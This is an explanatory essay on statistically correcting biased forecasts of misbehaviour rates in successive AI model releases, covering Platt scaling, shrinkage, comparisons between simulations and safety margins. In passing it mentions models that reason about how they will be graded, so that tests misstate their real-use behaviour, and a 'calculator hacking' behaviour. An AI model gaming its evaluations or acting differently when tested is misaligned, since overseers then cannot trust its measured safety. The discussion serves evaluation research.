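A multiplicative correction usually suits misbehaviour rates, because an error of 30 per 100,000 is small for a common behaviour and large for a rare one. The auditor takes the geometric mean of the past ratios of forecast to outcome, so that a forecast of half the true rate and one of double the true rate cancel out, and divides the next forecast by that mean.

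Neither method works well for probabilities, since adding 10 points to 95% gives 105%. The usual remedy is to fit a curve to past forecasts and outcomes:

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + d × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. A positive a raises every probability, and a d above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. Suppose an auditor thinks that events a panel gives 20% happen 30% of the time. With d = 1, correcting this requires a = 0.54, which also turns 5% into 8% and 40% into 53%. If she has only a handful of outcomes, she should fit only a, because estimating d as well takes much more data.

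### How well recalibration has worked

AI models that forecast news events tend to hedge, such as by giving 60% where 85% would be right. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in their own system using the curve above, a method called Platt scaling. They set a to 0 and d to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier research. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

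On questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, the average of ten AI forecasts per question had a Brier score of 0.1140. The correction lowered it to 0.1076. The score was 0.1071 when the team fitted the curve to other questions from the same set, but 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different set, which removed about half the benefit. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that allows any curve that never falls, scored 0.1097 in the first case and 0.1134 in the second, where it lost nearly all its benefit. An auditor should therefore be wary of applying a curve learned from general news questions to AI safety.

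Alur and colleagues also applied the curve to superforecasters' probabilities, and a d of 1.72 gave the best score. The superforecasters therefore seem to have been too cautious as well, but the researchers found that value using the known outcomes, which makes the correction look more effective than it is. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which also pushes probabilities towards the extremes, beat the community forecast on 64 AI questions, but it also gives more weight to users with a good record, which may explain the improvement.

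A curve fitted to a few dozen single forecasts could easily be wrong because of noise. In a test with 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the AI system's average score still varied a good deal from run to run when the team used one forecast per question.

Pushing probabilities towards the extremes is also dangerous when forecasting rare harms. With a d of 1.73, a 1% chance of a serious incident becomes about 1 in 2,900. If 1% was right, the corrected forecast understates the risk by a factor of nearly 30.

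### Shrinking the correction

An average of past errors contains both bias and leftover noise. Subtracting the full average from the next forecast removes the bias but adds the noise. If b is the true bias, s the standard deviation of the noise in a single forecast and n the number of past forecasts, a full correction reduces the expected squared error only when b² is greater than s²/n.

Nobody knows b, so the safer course is to subtract only a fraction w of the average past error. If t is the typical size of true biases in forecasts of this kind, the expected squared error that the choice of w can affect is:

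(1 − w)²t² + w²s²/n

The first term is the bias left uncorrected, and the second is the noise that the correction brings in. The sum is smallest when:

w = t² ÷ (t² + s²/n)

Suppose people's estimates of their own journey times are typically biased by 5 minutes. The commuter's errors had a variance of 8.5, so after five mornings w is 25 ÷ (25 + 8.5 ÷ 5) = 0.94, and she should add 6.6 of the 7 minutes to her next estimate. After Monday alone, when the drive took 6 minutes longer than she had estimated, w would have been 25 ÷ (25 + 8.5) = 0.75, and she should have added 4.5 minutes.

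### Corrections to the GPT-5.4 forecasts

Harassment looks like an ideal case for correction, because the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were 0.55, 0.52 and 0.58 times the measured rate in three successive releases. Their forecasts of hate were 0.53, 1.55 and 0.64 times the measured rate, so the first error did not predict the second.

The study does not correct its forecasts for past bias. We calculated the figures below from its rounded rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, using the errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to correct the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The last four columns show the multiplicative error, where 1 means a perfect forecast.

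| Behaviour | GPT-5.1, forecast ÷ measured | GPT-5.2, forecast ÷ measured | GPT-5.4 error, uncorrected | Fully corrected | Shrunk | Same correction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.49 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| Other sexual content | 1.23 | 0.43 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
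| Graphic violence | 0.93 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.90 | 1.69 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
| Extremism | 0.65 | 1.63 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.58 | 2.57 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 1.13 | 0.26 | 1.49 | 2.75 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| Average (geometric mean) | | | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

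The full correction for harassment divides the forecast of 36.5 by 0.535, the average of the two earlier ratios. This gives 68.3 per 100,000, close to the measured 63.4. But across the nine behaviours, full correction helps in four cases and hurts in five, including violent wrongdoing, where the original forecast was exactly right. The median error falls from 1.49 to 1.28, but the average error rises because two fairly good forecasts become more than double the measured rates.

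The shrunk correction uses the errors' own noise (s = 0.68 on the logarithmic scale) and assumes t = 0.4, meaning that a lasting bias typically puts forecasts off by a factor of about 1.5. The formula then gives w = 0.41. The harassment forecast rises only to 47, so it improves less, but the forecasts for violent wrongdoing and self-harm worsen much less. Six forecasts improve, though the average error hardly changes.

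An auditor could instead estimate t from the data. The average of the nine squared mean errors should be about t² + s²/2, and the noise term, s²/2, is 0.23. The actual average is only 0.21, so the best estimate of t is zero. On this evidence the best estimate of w is also zero, and none of the nine behaviours should get its own correction.

That seems too strict for harassment. With this much noise and nine behaviours, there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one pair of errors would match as closely as harassment's 0.55 and 0.52. But the third ratio was also close, at 0.58. Harassment is also common enough to measure well, with about 112 flagged replies for GPT-5.2 against about two for extremism. A smaller s for harassment would justify a larger correction.

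The overall bias did persist across the three releases. Averaged over the nine behaviours, the forecasts were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75 of the measured rates. Dividing every GPT-5.4 forecast by 0.73, the average for the first two releases, improves six of the nine and lowers the average error to 1.41. The close agreement between releases is partly luck, because the GPT-5.2 errors were so scattered that their 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3.

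The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also retrospective, so their errors may differ from those of forecasts made in advance. The idea of applying one correction to all nine behaviours came from the results for all three releases, so it still needs to be tested on a new release.

### Comparing two forecasts from the same pipeline

A developer can also remove a shared bias without estimating it, by comparing two simulations as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn the simulated change into a forecast of the new rate, an auditor can use:

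New forecast = old measured rate × (simulated new rate ÷ simulated old rate)

On a logarithmic scale, the error in the comparison is (b + e₁) − (b + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the noise in the two simulations. The bias b cancels, but if e₁ and e₂ are independent, the variance of the noise doubles from s² to 2s². The comparison then helps only when b² is greater than s², the same condition as for a full correction based on one past forecast.

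For harassment by GPT-5.4, the formula gives 56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) = 54.4 per 100,000, which is off by a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.74. It also improves the harassment forecasts for the other two releases. But across all nine behaviours and three releases, it improves 13 forecasts, worsens 13 and makes no difference to one. This count is also a new calculation from the study's rates.

Replaying the same conversations through both models also cancels some of the noise. When OpenAI did this, less serious misbehaviour fell from 19.46% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of 0.70. A developer could multiply Sol's measured rate in real use by this ratio to forecast Astra's.

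Comparisons can be informative even when the absolute numbers are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about how they will be graded. Comparable tests overstated how often these models ignored warnings in real use, but models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

### The case against correcting

The best argument against correction is that the forecasting method may have changed since the bias was measured. Williams and colleagues have since fixed the suspected main cause of their largest errors, such as the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. If the repaired simulation correctly forecast a rate of 20 per 100,000 for a later model, correcting for the old 21-fold underestimate would raise the forecast to more than 400 per 100,000.

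After a change, the corrected forecast can depend heavily on the type of correction. Dividing OpenAI's harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol by the old ratio of 0.535 would give 16, while adding the old average shortfall of 29 would give 38. Neither correction is justified, because the simulation and the measured rates had changed too much.

A change in the world can have the same effect. Forecasters who raise their estimates because AI progress exceeded their forecasts last year will overshoot if progress slows.

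A forecaster and the people who use her forecast may also both correct for the same bias. Suppose the true rate is 60 and a forecaster's method gives 33. She reads an audit, realises her method gives low forecasts, and publishes 60. A regulator who has read the same audit doesn't know she has already made the correction, divides her 60 by 0.55, and plans for 109.

These are good reasons for caution, but making no correction also assumes something, namely that the expected bias is zero. The shrinkage formula can allow for a changed method. If the correlation between the old and new biases is ρ, and both are typically of size t, the fraction becomes:

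w = ρt² ÷ (t² + s²/n)

With a ρ of 0.5, the 0.41 in the example above falls to about 0.21. After a complete redesign of the forecasting method, ρ might be close to zero, and the auditor should not correct the forecast. A developer can also measure the new method's bias directly by running it on earlier releases, provided nobody tunes it to the known outcomes, but it is better to fix the cause of an error than to correct forecasts for it.

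A forecast can be corrected twice for the same bias if readers don't know that the forecaster has already adjusted it. To prevent this, the forecaster can publish the raw forecast, the correction and the corrected forecast as separate numbers, and readers can use them without adding their own corrections. If she registers both forecasts before the outcome is known, the outcome will also show whether the correction made the forecast more accurate.

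### Safety margins

A company may have good reason to plan for a higher rate than it expects. If underestimating a harm costs four times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, the cheapest number to plan for is one that the outcome has only a 20% chance of exceeding. In general, the chance that the outcome will be at or below the planning figure should be:

Cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

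Suppose a developer's unbiased central forecast is 50 per 100,000, and its errors on a logarithmic scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is then an 80% chance that the outcome will be no higher than 50 × e^(0.84 × 0.5), or about 76. The developer should forecast 50 but prepare for 76. If overestimating and underestimating would be equally harmful, it needs no margin above 50.

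For a release decision, the chance of exceeding a limit matters more than the central forecast. With the same spread of errors, a forecast of 36.5 leaves a 26% chance that the rate will exceed a limit of 50. If delaying the release is a fifth as bad as exceeding the limit, the developer should delay whenever that chance is above 20%. It should therefore delay in this case, even though its central forecast is well below the limit.

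A safety margin belongs in the plan rather than the forecast, so that people can see it and debate its drawbacks. OpenAI, for example, did not need to inflate a forecast to set conservative cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI let harmless users retry blocked requests on less capable models, and planned to reduce the inconvenience as it learned from real use.

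Hidden margins also compound. If the testing team, the safety team and the board each quietly add 50%, the final figure is 3.4 times the original forecast. Readers who know only that figure cannot choose a margin to suit their own risks, and an auditor will mistake deliberate caution for bias. If the developer instead publishes 50 as its forecast and 76 as its 80% planning level, an auditor can check both. Over many independent forecasts, about half the outcomes should exceed the forecast and about a fifth should exceed the planning level.
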